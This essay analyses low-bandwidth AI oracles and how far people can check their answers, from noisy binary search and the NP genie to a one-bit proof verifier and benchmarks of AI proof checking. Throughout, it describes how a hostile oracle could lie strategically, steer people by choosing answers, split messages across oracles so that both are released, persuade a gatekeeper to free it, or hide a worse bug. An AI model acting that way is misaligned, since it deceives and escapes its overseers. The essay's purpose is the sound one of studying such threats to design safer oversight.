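At 90% accuracy, each answer gives 0.531 bits. Picking one number in a million takes 19.9 bits, so the search needs about 19.9 / 0.531, or 38 questions. That is roughly the best possible on average, according to a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). The bound rises with the certainty required, to about 42 questions at 99%. Both figures are approximations that become more accurate as the list gets longer.

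People can also repeat each question and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this approach and acknowledges that it needs noticeably more questions. Asking each of the 20 questions seven times takes 140 questions and finds the number about 95% of the time.

Correcting errors also weakens the protection that a short reply gives to people who read the raw answers, because 38 yes/no answers can carry 275 billion different messages, while 20 can carry about a million.

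### Errors made on purpose

Repeating a question works against random error because one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. But an AI that has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. Pelc describes a version of the game for this kind of permanent fault, in which repeating a question doesn't help and the questioner has to cross-check with different ones. With at most one error and more than three candidates, this takes no more questions than the ordinary game.

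Deliberate errors are harder to deal with. A hostile oracle can send a search into the wrong half of a list by giving the same false answer 1,000 times, which makes the majority vote unanimous and wrong. If there is no limit on how often it can lie, its answers carry no information.

*On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) studies a liar who can falsify only a fixed share of the answers but chooses which ones. If that share is half, the liar can answer yes and no equally often when asked whether the hidden number's last digit is odd, so both possibilities fit the rules. When questions come one at a time, the questioner can be sure of winning on a long list only if the liar falsifies less than a third of the answers. The limit falls to a quarter if the liar sees all the questions first. It rises to a half if the liar must stay within its share at every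 stage, because it can't save its lies for the end.

The table shows roughly how many questions it takes to find one number among a million. The random-error column uses the formula above. The other column uses a strategy from Dhagat and colleagues, which may not need the fewest possible questions.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors fall at random | A liar chooses where they fall |
|---|---|---|
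| 10% | 38 | 60 |
| 20% | 72 | 100 |
| 30% | 168 | 400 |
| 40% | 686 | No strategy works |

The right-hand column applies only if people know the maximum share of answers the oracle will falsify. Nothing forces a hostile oracle to stay within such a limit. It could answer truthfully in every trial and lie in the one search where lying would benefit it most.

Checking the result gives people better protection. If the historian opens the box and finds no letter, she knows the search failed, however consistent the answers were. A hostile oracle can keep her from finding the letter, but it can't make her accept an empty box. Pelc's survey includes a game with "half-lies", in which a no may be false but a yes is always true. People can approximate this with a real oracle by believing a yes only after they have seen the evidence for it.

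### The NP genie

In *The NP genie* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a genie that could answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person once they knew where to look, with no need to trust the genie. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and Aaronson borrowed the name for questions about the world. His examples included where to dig for the Ark of the Covenant, what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and a sketch of how to settle whether P = NP.

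He limited the genie to 1,000 characters of plain English, or 8,000 bits. He added that it could do more or less the same job with "hotter" or "colder" hints. This works by binary search, in which each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. As in Pre-Crime 2, a few dozen bits can specify a place. 29 yes/no answers are enough to pick out one square kilometre of the Earth's surface, which a ship could then search for wreckage. A wrong answer would waste the voyage, but it couldn't persuade anyone that the wreckage was there.

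The hints work best where searching is hard and checking is easy. A reader named Lou Scheffer thought that the genie would save science only about 50 years, because checking a discovery often requires much of the same technology as making it. Someone who learned the structure of DNA in 1900 couldn't have confirmed it without X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. Scheffer thought the genie would be most useful for problems with a huge search space and simple tools, such as finding buried manuscripts with a shovel. The same would be true of an oracle that answers in a few bits, since a few bits can specify where to dig but can't explain a new technique.

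Another reader, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, objected that people are bad at checking answers. If they ask for a plan to solve climate change that humanity will expect to work, they'll get one that sounds good but may not work. He thought that even a design for a fusion power plant had the same problem. Binary search could make it worse, because people could use it to find the most convincing plan. He suggested asking afterwards whether any argument would convince people that the plan was a bad idea, but he still suspected that an adversarial oracle would be more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia.

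His objection applies strongly to plans but much less to things that a simple procedure can check. Aaronson noted that mathematics has this advantage, because people can expand a 1,000-character sketch into a full proof and then check it mechanically. Few other questions in the discussion had so clear a test. One reader asked how anyone who dug up the Ark would know that it was the Ark. Aaronson eventually complained that many commenters had ignored the requirement that people be able to check the answer.

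A question can be dangerous even if people can check the answer. Aaronson's favourite suggestion was to ask what to tweet at Donald Trump to make him resign, which people could check by posting the tweet and seeing whether he resigned. It was a joke, but an oracle that could answer it could also find the words to persuade a gatekeeper to release it, and the oracle would be free by the time the test showed that its answer worked.

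Like the satisfiability oracle, the genie gives people nothing to check when it answers no. A reader called Malcolm pointed this out and called such an answer entirely unhelpful. Aaronson replied that people learn from it that no evidence exists, which they might never learn otherwise. That is true if the genie never lies. If people don't trust the oracle, they can conclude from a no only that it failed to find anything or chose not to say.

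### Splitting a 1,024-way answer

Binary search splits one long answer into many short ones, but this doesn't always make the long answer safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people are confident only in the safety of messages up to 5 bits long. Someone might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the last 5. Each oracle can send only 32 messages, all of them harmless, but the combined answer is one of 1,024 messages, and nobody has approved all of those.

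If people can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both oracles released. If people can check the first half alone, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down and only then start the second.

The search for a faulty software change passes this test. With 1,024 changes, the first 5 bits pick out a block of 32 consecutive changes. The developer runs the version just before the block and the last version in it. If the first works and the second fails, those 5 bits are right, and she can safely ask for the rest. A safe with 1,024 possible combinations fails the test, because nobody can check the first 5 bits until they have all 10.

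Reading off a rota fails this test too. To check the decisions about the first 25 nurses, the manager would need to know whether any valid rota contains them, which is the hard question she is using the oracle to answer. She therefore has to treat all 51 answers as one message, about as long as six typed characters. For a problem with 5,000 variables, the message could be up to 625 characters long, enough for a persuasive paragraph. She can protect herself by having a simple program ask the questions, check the finished solution and show it to her only if it meets every condition. The oracle can then send her only messages that are also valid solutions.

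## The oracle that only says whether a theorem can be proved

People could go one step further than the hospital manager and learn only that a solution exists, without ever seeing it. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes a machine that reports only whether a mathematical theorem can be proved.

In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and finally limits its replies to a few bits. When Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits, Alice says she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Bob answers that an AI with the wrong goals could cooperate with AIs that don't exist yet, so its choice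 of policy might help a hostile one come to power.

Alice's last design takes that choice away from the AI:

1. People choose a theorem in advance.
2. The AI writes a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms about collections from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics.
3. A simple program, the verifier, checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
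4. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier.

People see one bit and never read the proof. Bob agrees that this system might actually work, but says that it is now useless.

### What a 1 and a 0 mean

A 1 is trustworthy even if the AI is hostile, because a correct verifier rejects every invalid proof. A 0, like a no from the NP genie, shows only that the AI either found no valid proof or withheld one.

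A true statement may have no proof. *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes an example from Aaronson's work with Adam Yedidia, a program for a very simple imaginary computer with 7,918 internal states. The program runs forever if a certain strong theory of sets is consistent, but Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory can't prove that it does, even with the axiom of choice. Given the statement that the program runs forever, Alice's machine would output 0 however capable the AI was.

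They can learn more by running the machine on both a statement and its negation. A 1 on the negation means that the statement is false, while two 0s leave the question open. A computer that tried every possible proof in turn would eventually find one for any provable statement, but would search forever if none existed. No computer can always stop with a correct answer on whether a proof exists. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it stops, so a machine that could decide this for every statement could also solve the halting problem. The forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains that the two abilities are equivalent. In practice, people would set a time limit and accept that some 0s only mean the time ran out.

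Fermat's last theorem shows how a 0 could mislead. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Horgan (1993) reported in *The Death of Proof*, in *Scientific American*, that mathematicians had accepted the claim largely because of the reputations of Wiles and those whose work he had built on. One observer thought that only one mathematician in a thousand was qualified to judge the proof. The proof had a gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. A verifier would have correctly output 0 for the 1993 proof, even though the theorem is true.

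A hostile AI can also choose which proofs to supply. Suppose a company submits ten correct versions of a program for verification. By choosing which to prove, the AI can produce any of 1,024 patterns of 0s and 1s, which is enough to steer the company towards the version the AI prefers. But it can't get a faulty version accepted if people stated the theorem correctly.

### Why Bob calls it useless

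Alice suggests asking the machine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about the pattern of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could advance mathematics in general, and Bob objects that this would be only one more contribution among many. Alice insists that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

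Bob's better argument is drawn from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which was then studying how to make advanced AI safe. Its researchers almost never have an exact theorem in mind without knowing whether it follows from the axioms, and Bob says this situation has never lasted more than about seven days. The machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but it would put MIRI's ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of MIRI's work is thinking up the theorems.

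Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. It might, for example, outline a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. Bob fears that the AI would hide a trick in the outline that would let it take over. Under Alice's proposal, the AI would choose the ideas that future AI systems are built on, and its output would no longer be a single bit.

The page is an unfinished draft. A reminder to finish the conversation interrupts it partway through, and the rest, including the argument about theorems, is in short lower-case notes. Bob's figures are one group's guesses about its own work, and Alice never gives an example of a theorem with a practical use.

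For famous conjectures, Bob is largely right that a yes would change little outside mathematics. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Michael Rabin then removed the need for the hypothesis by adapting the test to use random choices. After 40 rounds, the adapted test accepts a given non-prime number with a probability of at most 1 in 4^40, or about 1 in 10^24. Software that makes encryption keys can rely on this test, so a proof of the hypothesis would do little to make bank accounts safer.

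### Theorems that engineers need

People can also state many practical questions as theorems. According to Sarma and Hay, engineers use theorem provers largely to verify hardware and critical software, where a mistake can have serious consequences.

Suppose engineers have written the software for an insulin pump and a formal statement that the pump never delivers more than a set dose in an hour. If the oracle answers 1, they know the statement is true without reading the proof. If there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $50 million, a check that catches it in time is worth about $1 million on average. Unlike MIRI's researchers, who rarely had a definite theorem to check, these engineers have one every time they change the software.

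The 1 guarantees only the properties written in the statement. If the statement doesn't also require the pump to stop when its sensor fails, software that keeps pumping can still get a 1. Engineers can add that condition once they notice it is missing, but nobody knows how to write the statement for an AI system that must never deceive its users. Bob's point about thinking up theorems applies most strongly to such systems.

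A computer has already supplied something close to a one-bit answer in pure mathematics. The four-colour conjecture is that four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Horgan writes that in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a prediction about the behaviour of some 2,000 maps. A computer checked the maps for about 1,000 hours and confirmed the prediction. The answer was so valuable because, after the reduction, a yes was enough to prove the whole conjecture.

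Anyone who also wants the proof can extract it as the hospital manager extracted her rota, by asking "Is there a proof of at most 10,000 symbols that begins with *s*?" and extending *s* one step at a time. At 6 bits per symbol, that would take about 60,000 answers, enough for the AI to send its users up to two and a half pages of ordinary text.

### What it is worth to know that an answer exists

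Even a bare yes may help someone still trying to prove a theorem. In the early 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, compared science to codebreaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message isn't gibberish. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He therefore thought that the one secret about the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built.

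Wiener's fifty per cent was a figure of speech, and he gave no measurement to support it. The bomb is also a poor test of his claim, because the US government published a long technical account of the project in August 1945 and spies gave the Soviet Union details of the design. The Soviet test of 1949 therefore doesn't show how much it helped just to know that a bomb could be built.

Wiener's book also describes three secret projects during the Second World War, each of which had to find the same mathematical solution separately. He thought this caused a delay of six months to a year, and probably considerably more. Telling the other teams that a solution existed might have helped them, but giving them a copy would have avoided the whole delay.

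The best-known case in Wiener's favour is the perfect graph conjecture. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. It is perfect if the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours equals the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and if the same is true of every smaller graph made by deleting points and their lines. The conjecture says that a perfect graph stays perfect if you remove its lines and join every pair of points that was not joined before.

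The Microsoft blog post *Once you know something can be done, doing it is much easier* describes a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for years and believed it was false. When he heard that somebody had proved it, he found his own proof within 90 minutes. The post doesn't name him, but he was D. R. Fulkerson, and the proof he had heard about was by László Lovász. In another account, Fulkerson took a matter of hours. He had nearly proved the conjecture before he gave up and began looking for counterexamples, so after hearing the news he returned to work that was almost finished.

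Fulkerson also learned a lot from that yes because he had expected a no. Someone who is 90% sure that a conjecture is true gets only about 0.15 bits from a yes, since −log2(0.9) ≈ 0.15, while someone who gives it a 5% chance gets about 4.3 bits. Most mathematicians already expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a yes would redirect their work less than the news redirected Fulkerson's.

A surprising no could save even more effort. Horgan describes a conjecture by Franz Mertens that would have strongly supported the Riemann hypothesis. By the early 1980s, computers had confirmed it for at least the first 10 billion whole numbers. In 1984, computation showed that it eventually fails, perhaps only at numbers far too large to write out. If the oracle had returned 1 for the negation of Mertens's conjecture, anyone still looking for a proof would have known to stop.

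The Fulkerson story is also the kind that people repeat, whereas nobody collects cases in which a mathematician heard that a conjecture was true and still got nowhere. Fermat's last theorem comes close to being such a case. After June 1993 the experts knew Wiles's whole strategy and had good reason to believe the theorem was true, but it still took him more than a year to close the gap in his proof.

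### Why mathematicians want the proof

Mathematicians have mostly been unenthusiastic about a verdict without a proof. Ronald Graham, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told Horgan it would be discouraging if a computer confirmed the Riemann hypothesis but nobody could understand the proof. Pierre Deligne, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that he believed a proof if he understood it. He didn't believe proofs done by computer, because computers also make mistakes and theirs are much harder to find. A verifier addresses his worry about mistakes, but doesn't give him a proof he can understand.

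*On the Roles of Proof in Mathematics* (2008) quotes a similar question from the mathematician John Franks, who asked in 1989 who would be satisfied if God announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true but withheld the proof. Proofs often contain smaller results that are useful in themselves, which a list of true theorems would leave out. Proofs can also suggest new theorems.

The paper's example is Hillel Furstenberg's proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Endre Szemerédi had already proved that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as 5, 12, 19, 26. Furstenberg then found a different proof using methods from the study of systems that change over time. A one-bit verdict would have been useless by then because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but they went on to use Furstenberg's methods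 to prove new theorems.

A remark attributed to Riemann expresses the opposite view. In a version quoted in the physics forum thread *Riemann on Deductive vs Creative Reasoning*, he wished he had the theorems, because then he would find the proofs easily enough. The attribution is uncertain, and his own hypothesis is a counterexample, since he stated it in 1859 and nobody had proved it more than 160 years later.

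For people who only use a theorem, however, a reliable 1 is nearly as good as a proof. In the early 1990s, Robert Boyer of the University of Texas led the QED Project, which planned to put all of mathematics into one database that automated proof checkers could verify. Horgan quotes its manifesto's promise that people could build on results without understanding their details.

### When an AI can write out the whole proof

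Alice's machine discards the proof, but an AI can now give people the whole proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, so readers get both the argument and the result of the check.

If the manuscripts average ten pages, they contain about 170 million bits of text. Alice's machine would have released only 722 bits. Mathematicians would not have received the methods and intermediate results, which Franks valued more than the verdict. Bob would have asked whether 170 million bits from an AI that people don't fully trust are safe to read. An AI has less room to mislead readers in a proof about whole numbers than in a proposed design for its successors, but Lean checks only the formal proof, not the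 explanations around it.

Readers of the manuscripts without Lean proofs can't even be sure that the theorems can be proved. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). If a specialist needed a week to check each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take almost 14 years. A verifier could save much of that time, but somebody would still have to confirm that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because Lean can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

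When proofs are plentiful, experts' time becomes scarce, as do understanding and good questions, which Deligne and Bob cared about. A one-bit verdict saves experts some time but adds no understanding, and it can help with questions only if somebody else proposes them.

A simple program can do part of that. Horgan mentions Graffiti, a program by Siemion Fajtlowicz that had proposed thousands of conjectures about graphs. If mathematicians gave Alice's machine 5,000 of them, along with the negation of each, the machine would return 10,000 bits, which would settle every conjecture the AI could prove or disprove. The AI would not influence which conjectures were on the list. But Graffiti can only combine ideas mathematicians have already defined, so it would never have proposed a tiling agent, and most of the 5,000 answers would probably interest nobody.

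In 1993 David Mumford, another Fields medallist, was a judge for a $100,000 prize for the first computer program to devise a theorem with a "profound effect" on mathematics. He doubted that anybody would claim it within a hundred years. That forecast looks much less safe after the 2026 manuscripts. But Alice's machine could not win the prize, because a program that devises a theorem must state it, and her machine can only output 0 or 1.

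## Checking proofs, code and plans that people wrote

Alice's machine checked proofs that an AI had written. People can also write the proof, program or plan themselves and ask the oracle to look for mistakes. The oracle then can't plant anything in the work, but it can still miss a mistake, hide one, or report one that isn't there.

Suppose a bank asks an oracle about its payment software. If the oracle answers "there is a fault at line 412", a programmer can check that in an hour or so by reading the line and the code around it. If it answers "there is no fault", she can't confirm it without reading the whole program. People therefore have to trust an all-clear unless they have stated the property as a theorem and a proof checker has confirmed it, as with the insulin pump.

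People can estimate how far to trust an oracle's all-clear by planting known faults and checking whether it finds them, as the hospital manager planted solvable problems. The estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones.

### Bug Finder

Wei Dai's "Bug Finder", another entry in the 2019 contest, asks only for answers that people can check. The oracle identifies the most serious bug in a program by its location in the code and its type, such as an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), a buffer overflow (data written past the end of the memory reserved for it) or insecure cryptography. Experts search that location for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

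If an oracle names the line and type of a fault in a program with 500,000 lines and eight fault types, it has 4 million possible answers, so its answer takes about 22 bits. If an expert can read 200 lines an hour, reading the whole program takes 2,500 hours, while reading the 200 lines around that line takes one. Each answer only tells people where to look, so a wrong one wastes an hour of their time.

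Naming the fault type takes three of the 22 bits and makes the test stricter. Experts who study any 200 lines long enough will probably find something to complain about, but they are much less likely to find a buffer overflow just because the oracle named one. People could also add the blind comparison with random picks from Overlooked Comment.

Dai suggested that existing software for locating faults could reduce the number of bits. If the software picks out the 5,000 most suspicious lines, 40,000 possible answers remain, and choosing among them takes about 15 bits. But the oracle then can't identify a bug on any other line, and people most need an oracle to find the bugs that ordinary software misses.

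The experts can confirm that the bug is real but not that it is the most serious one, because that would require showing that nothing worse exists. A hostile oracle could name a moderate bug and leave a worse one for an attacker to use. It would lose some reward, but nobody would know it had done this. People can reduce this risk by checking each answer, fixing the bug and asking again. Ten rounds take only 220 bits, or about 27 characters of text. Anyone else with a copy of the program could ask the same question, and Dai noted that such questions could help attackers as well as defenders.

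The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find security faults, had similar rules. According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*, an entrant's account, a bug counted in the qualifying round only if the system also supplied an input that triggered it, the recorded code change that introduced it, and the type of security check that would fail. With 1,000 recorded changes and eight types of check, the last two items, a place and a fault type, take about 13 bits.

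An input that triggers the bug takes many more bits. One of 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits long, and an oracle could write almost anything in it. But with the input, a simple program can test the claim without an expert. Like Alice's verifier, the program could report a single bit, and people would never see the input. However, an input that triggers a security fault may be an attack on the computer that runs it, so that computer would have to be as well isolated as the oracle. In Dai's design, the experts have to confirm the bug themselves, which takes longer, but the oracle doesn't write anything.

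### What a yes/no verdict saves

An oracle can also judge whether an argument is flawed without locating the flaw. Suppose people have 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are flawed, and the oracle flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle flags it | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Oracle passes it | 10 | 810 | 820 |

If 100 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, an oracle that judges 90% of both the flawed and the sound ones correctly will flag 90 flawed arguments and 90 sound ones. Half of its flags are wrong because sound arguments outnumber flawed ones nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 were flawed, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 sound ones, or 11 false alarms for every flaw it catches.

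If an expert needs ten hours to check an argument, checking the 180 flagged ones takes 1,800 hours and finds 90 flaws, or one every 20 hours. Checking 180 randomly chosen arguments takes just as long and finds about 18.

Whether the oracle saves time depends on what people would have done without it. If experts would have checked all 1,000 arguments, it saves them 8,200 hours but misses 10 flaws among the 820 it passed. If one missed flaw could bring down an aircraft, the experts still have to check those 820 and save no time. If nobody would have checked any of the arguments, the oracle adds 1,800 hours of work, because experts now have to check the 180 it didn't pass.

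That last case is common. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that reviewers rarely check all the proofs in papers submitted to STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. An oracle would find errors that now go unnoticed, but somebody would have to find the time to deal with the proofs it flagged.

False alarms also take longer to deal with than real flaws. A reader can stop once she finds a flaw, but if there is none, she has to go through the whole argument and may still wonder whether she missed one.

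### How well AI models judge proofs

The oracle in the example is slightly better than the best AI model tested in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). Six models judged whether proofs of Olympiad-level problems were correct. Other AI models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects. The oracle would score 90%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7%, and the weakest model, the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B, scored 76.6%.

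The wording of the question changed the balance between missed flaws and false alarms. Naik and colleagues searched for instructions to help models find errors and ended up with 12 sets. Using all 12, one of the smaller models found 137 of 140 known errors. But some sets made models reject as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, the 900 sound arguments in the example would produce 336 false alarms instead of 90. The researchers got better results by combining several sets and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 judgements were favourable.

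When the models missed errors, they sometimes repeated an invalid step from the proof and approved it. At other times they noticed a gap, made up an argument to fill it, and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there all along.

A grade from 0 to 7 takes only 3 bits and indicates how bad the flaws are. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI grading on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with errors planted in them. It measured agreement with expert graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. The lower figure is more relevant to an oracle that checks new work, because nobody has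 a correct solution to give it.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader marked 840 solutions by 14 AI models. Its average grade for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averages hide mistakes about individual solutions, because grades that are too high cancel out grades that are too low. These correlations therefore don't show that the grader is reliable enough for someone who asks about a single proof. The researchers advised people to keep checking individual grades.

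There is less evidence about proofs from research mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard model found the errors in 8 of 10 flawed proofs. With only ten proofs, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The hardest flawed proofs used false claims that the model didn't know about in an argument that looked rigorous. New research often uses results that few people know well, so an oracle checking it might often encounter such proofs.

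### Detecting a fault and locating it

A model can correctly reject a proof and still point to the wrong step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 350 AI-written Olympiad proofs in which experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. For each proof, the model had to answer either "correct" or the number of that step. This is close to how a low-bandwidth oracle would work, since a 31-step proof has 32 possible answers and each answer therefore takes 5 bits.

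GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, correctly judged whether a proof was flawed in 88.3% of cases, but gave the exact answer in 72.3%. In the other 56 cases, it correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a similar gap, scoring 89.1% and 71.7%. On 200 university-level proofs, GPT-5.4 scored 87% and 75%.

To see the effect of this gap, suppose each of the 1,000 arguments in the earlier example has 31 steps and an expert can check one step in half an hour. If the oracle names a step each time it flags an argument, checking all 180 flags takes 90 hours instead of 1,800. But if it names the right step in only four out of five of the flawed arguments it catches, the experts find 72 of those 90 flaws. They dismiss the other 18 as false alarms because the steps they checked were sound. Together with the 10 that the oracle passed, 28 flawed arguments get through instead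 of 10. People could recover some of these by asking the oracle for a second choice of step whenever the first is sound.

Wang and colleagues split each proof into smaller steps and checked the suspicious ones in Lean. This raised GPT-5.4's scores to 93.7% for detecting flawed proofs and 81.4% for exact answers on the Olympiad problems.

Locating errors in full research papers is harder. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, and recorded each error as a short location, such as "Lemma 4.1". GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, missed about 40% of the errors after eight attempts per paper. It also reported several places per paper that didn't match any known error. Some of these may be real but unnoticed errors, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

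Barkallah and colleagues could count false alarms in a smaller set of 16 AI-written proofs because mathematicians had refereed each one, finding 24 errors in 13 of them. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors when it read the proofs directly, and 76% of the errors it reported matched the referees'. When it first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks and checked each block separately, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports matched.

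These percentages are probably higher than they would be on ordinary work, because most of the proofs were flawed. If 13 out of every 16 arguments in the earlier example were flawed, about 97% of the arguments the same oracle flagged would actually be flawed, instead of 50%.

### Errors in published papers

Jayaram and colleagues at Google tested the company's checking tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that were later corrected or retracted. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors. The tool, which splits a paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 of the errors. The researchers didn't count false alarms in this test.

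They also offered the tool to authors about to submit papers to STOC and to ICML, a machine learning conference. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, more than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own work and can quickly dismiss a mistaken comment, so they can put up with many false alarms. A referee reading the paper for the first time would need much longer to dismiss each one.

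In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 papers, and the researchers reviewed these themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor. The researchers had chosen only papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in copies of their own papers.

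An automated paper checker did much worse in *sciwrite-lint* (2026). Another AI model rated 379 of its findings: 14% as right, 60% as false alarms and 26% as uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from matching references to database entries by title. The checker did find 67 of the 68 broken citations and cross-references that the researchers planted, with no false alarms, because simple rules can detect those.

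Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times didn't turn up any more errors, but all the systems together found 93. People with access to several different oracles would therefore do better to ask each one once than to ask one repeatedly.

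The systems in Litvak's test could make any number of comments, and GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers. Nobody checked the 441 that didn't match a planted error. Some may have identified real problems in the original papers, and others may have been false alarms. A low-bandwidth oracle could point to only one place per answer, so people would have less to sort through. But it would probably find fewer errors with ten answers than GPT-5.5 found with 512 comments, and we can't tell from Litvak's results how well the models could rank their own comments.

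The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system asked about it. Such errors would be even harder to report if the oracle had to answer by choosing one of the paper's lines, because a missing sentence has no line number. The oracle could instead choose from a list of error types that includes omissions. Litvak drew up 62 types of error in psychology papers, so an oracle could name one with about 6 bits, and one of the types could be "does not state whether it reports every measure".

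Omissions matter even more in plans. A city's flood plan might list every street to evacuate but omit who has the keys to the pumping station. Suppose the plan has 40 sections and planners have written a list of 62 common faults, including "nobody is responsible for this task". An oracle could name a section and a fault with about 11 bits, and the planners could check the answer in a few minutes. An answer such as "section 12 relies on an unrealistic forecast" would be much harder to judge, since they might not know whether it was right until the next flood. Plan Criticism partly avoids this difficulty by having people spend time on the oracle's criticism before they judge it.

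### When the verdict comes without reasons

Someone who learns only that a 40-page paper contains an error may not know what to do next. *FLAWS* (2025) similarly argues that human reviewers can't easily act on AI reviews that give an overall assessment without saying where the errors are.

The problem is worse for long documents, because almost all of them contain some mistake. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. If an oracle said yes that often when asked whether a paper contains a mistake, each answer would carry only about 0.07 bits on average, because readers could almost always guess it.

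Knowing the location of the error solves most of this problem. It takes about 5 bits to identify one result in a paper with 40 numbered theorems, lemmas and other results, and the reader then has to check only that result instead of the whole paper. One author who used Google's tool at a conference described the bug it found as "embarrassingly simple", although his team had missed it for months. An expert who knew where to look could probably have found it without an explanation. His team still had to write seven or eight new pages to repair the paper.

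An error's location doesn't show how much the error matters. Barkallah and colleagues quote the correction notes for two papers in their collection. In one, the author corrected a calculation in Lemma 4.1 and the main results stayed the same. In the other, the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. The oracle could rate seriousness on a four-point scale with 2 more bits, but the rating would be less reliable than the location. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62.

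Knowing the type of fault can also help an expert who has already read the passage and believed it. In one test paper, Google's tool found a false claim about a kind of map between mathematical spaces and constructed a counterexample. A low-bandwidth oracle couldn't have supplied the counterexample, but if its possible answers distinguished "this claim is false" from "this claim needs more justification", the expert would know to look for one instead of trying to fill in the proof.

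Suppose an oracle checks a 31-step argument and either names one step and one of eight types of fault, or answers "no fault". It has 249 possible answers, so its reply takes about 8 bits. A page of explanation takes 24,000 bits. The explanation would save an expert more time, but it could also persuade her that a sound step is wrong. With only 8 bits, she has to work out what is wrong herself, so she believes in the fault for her own reasons.

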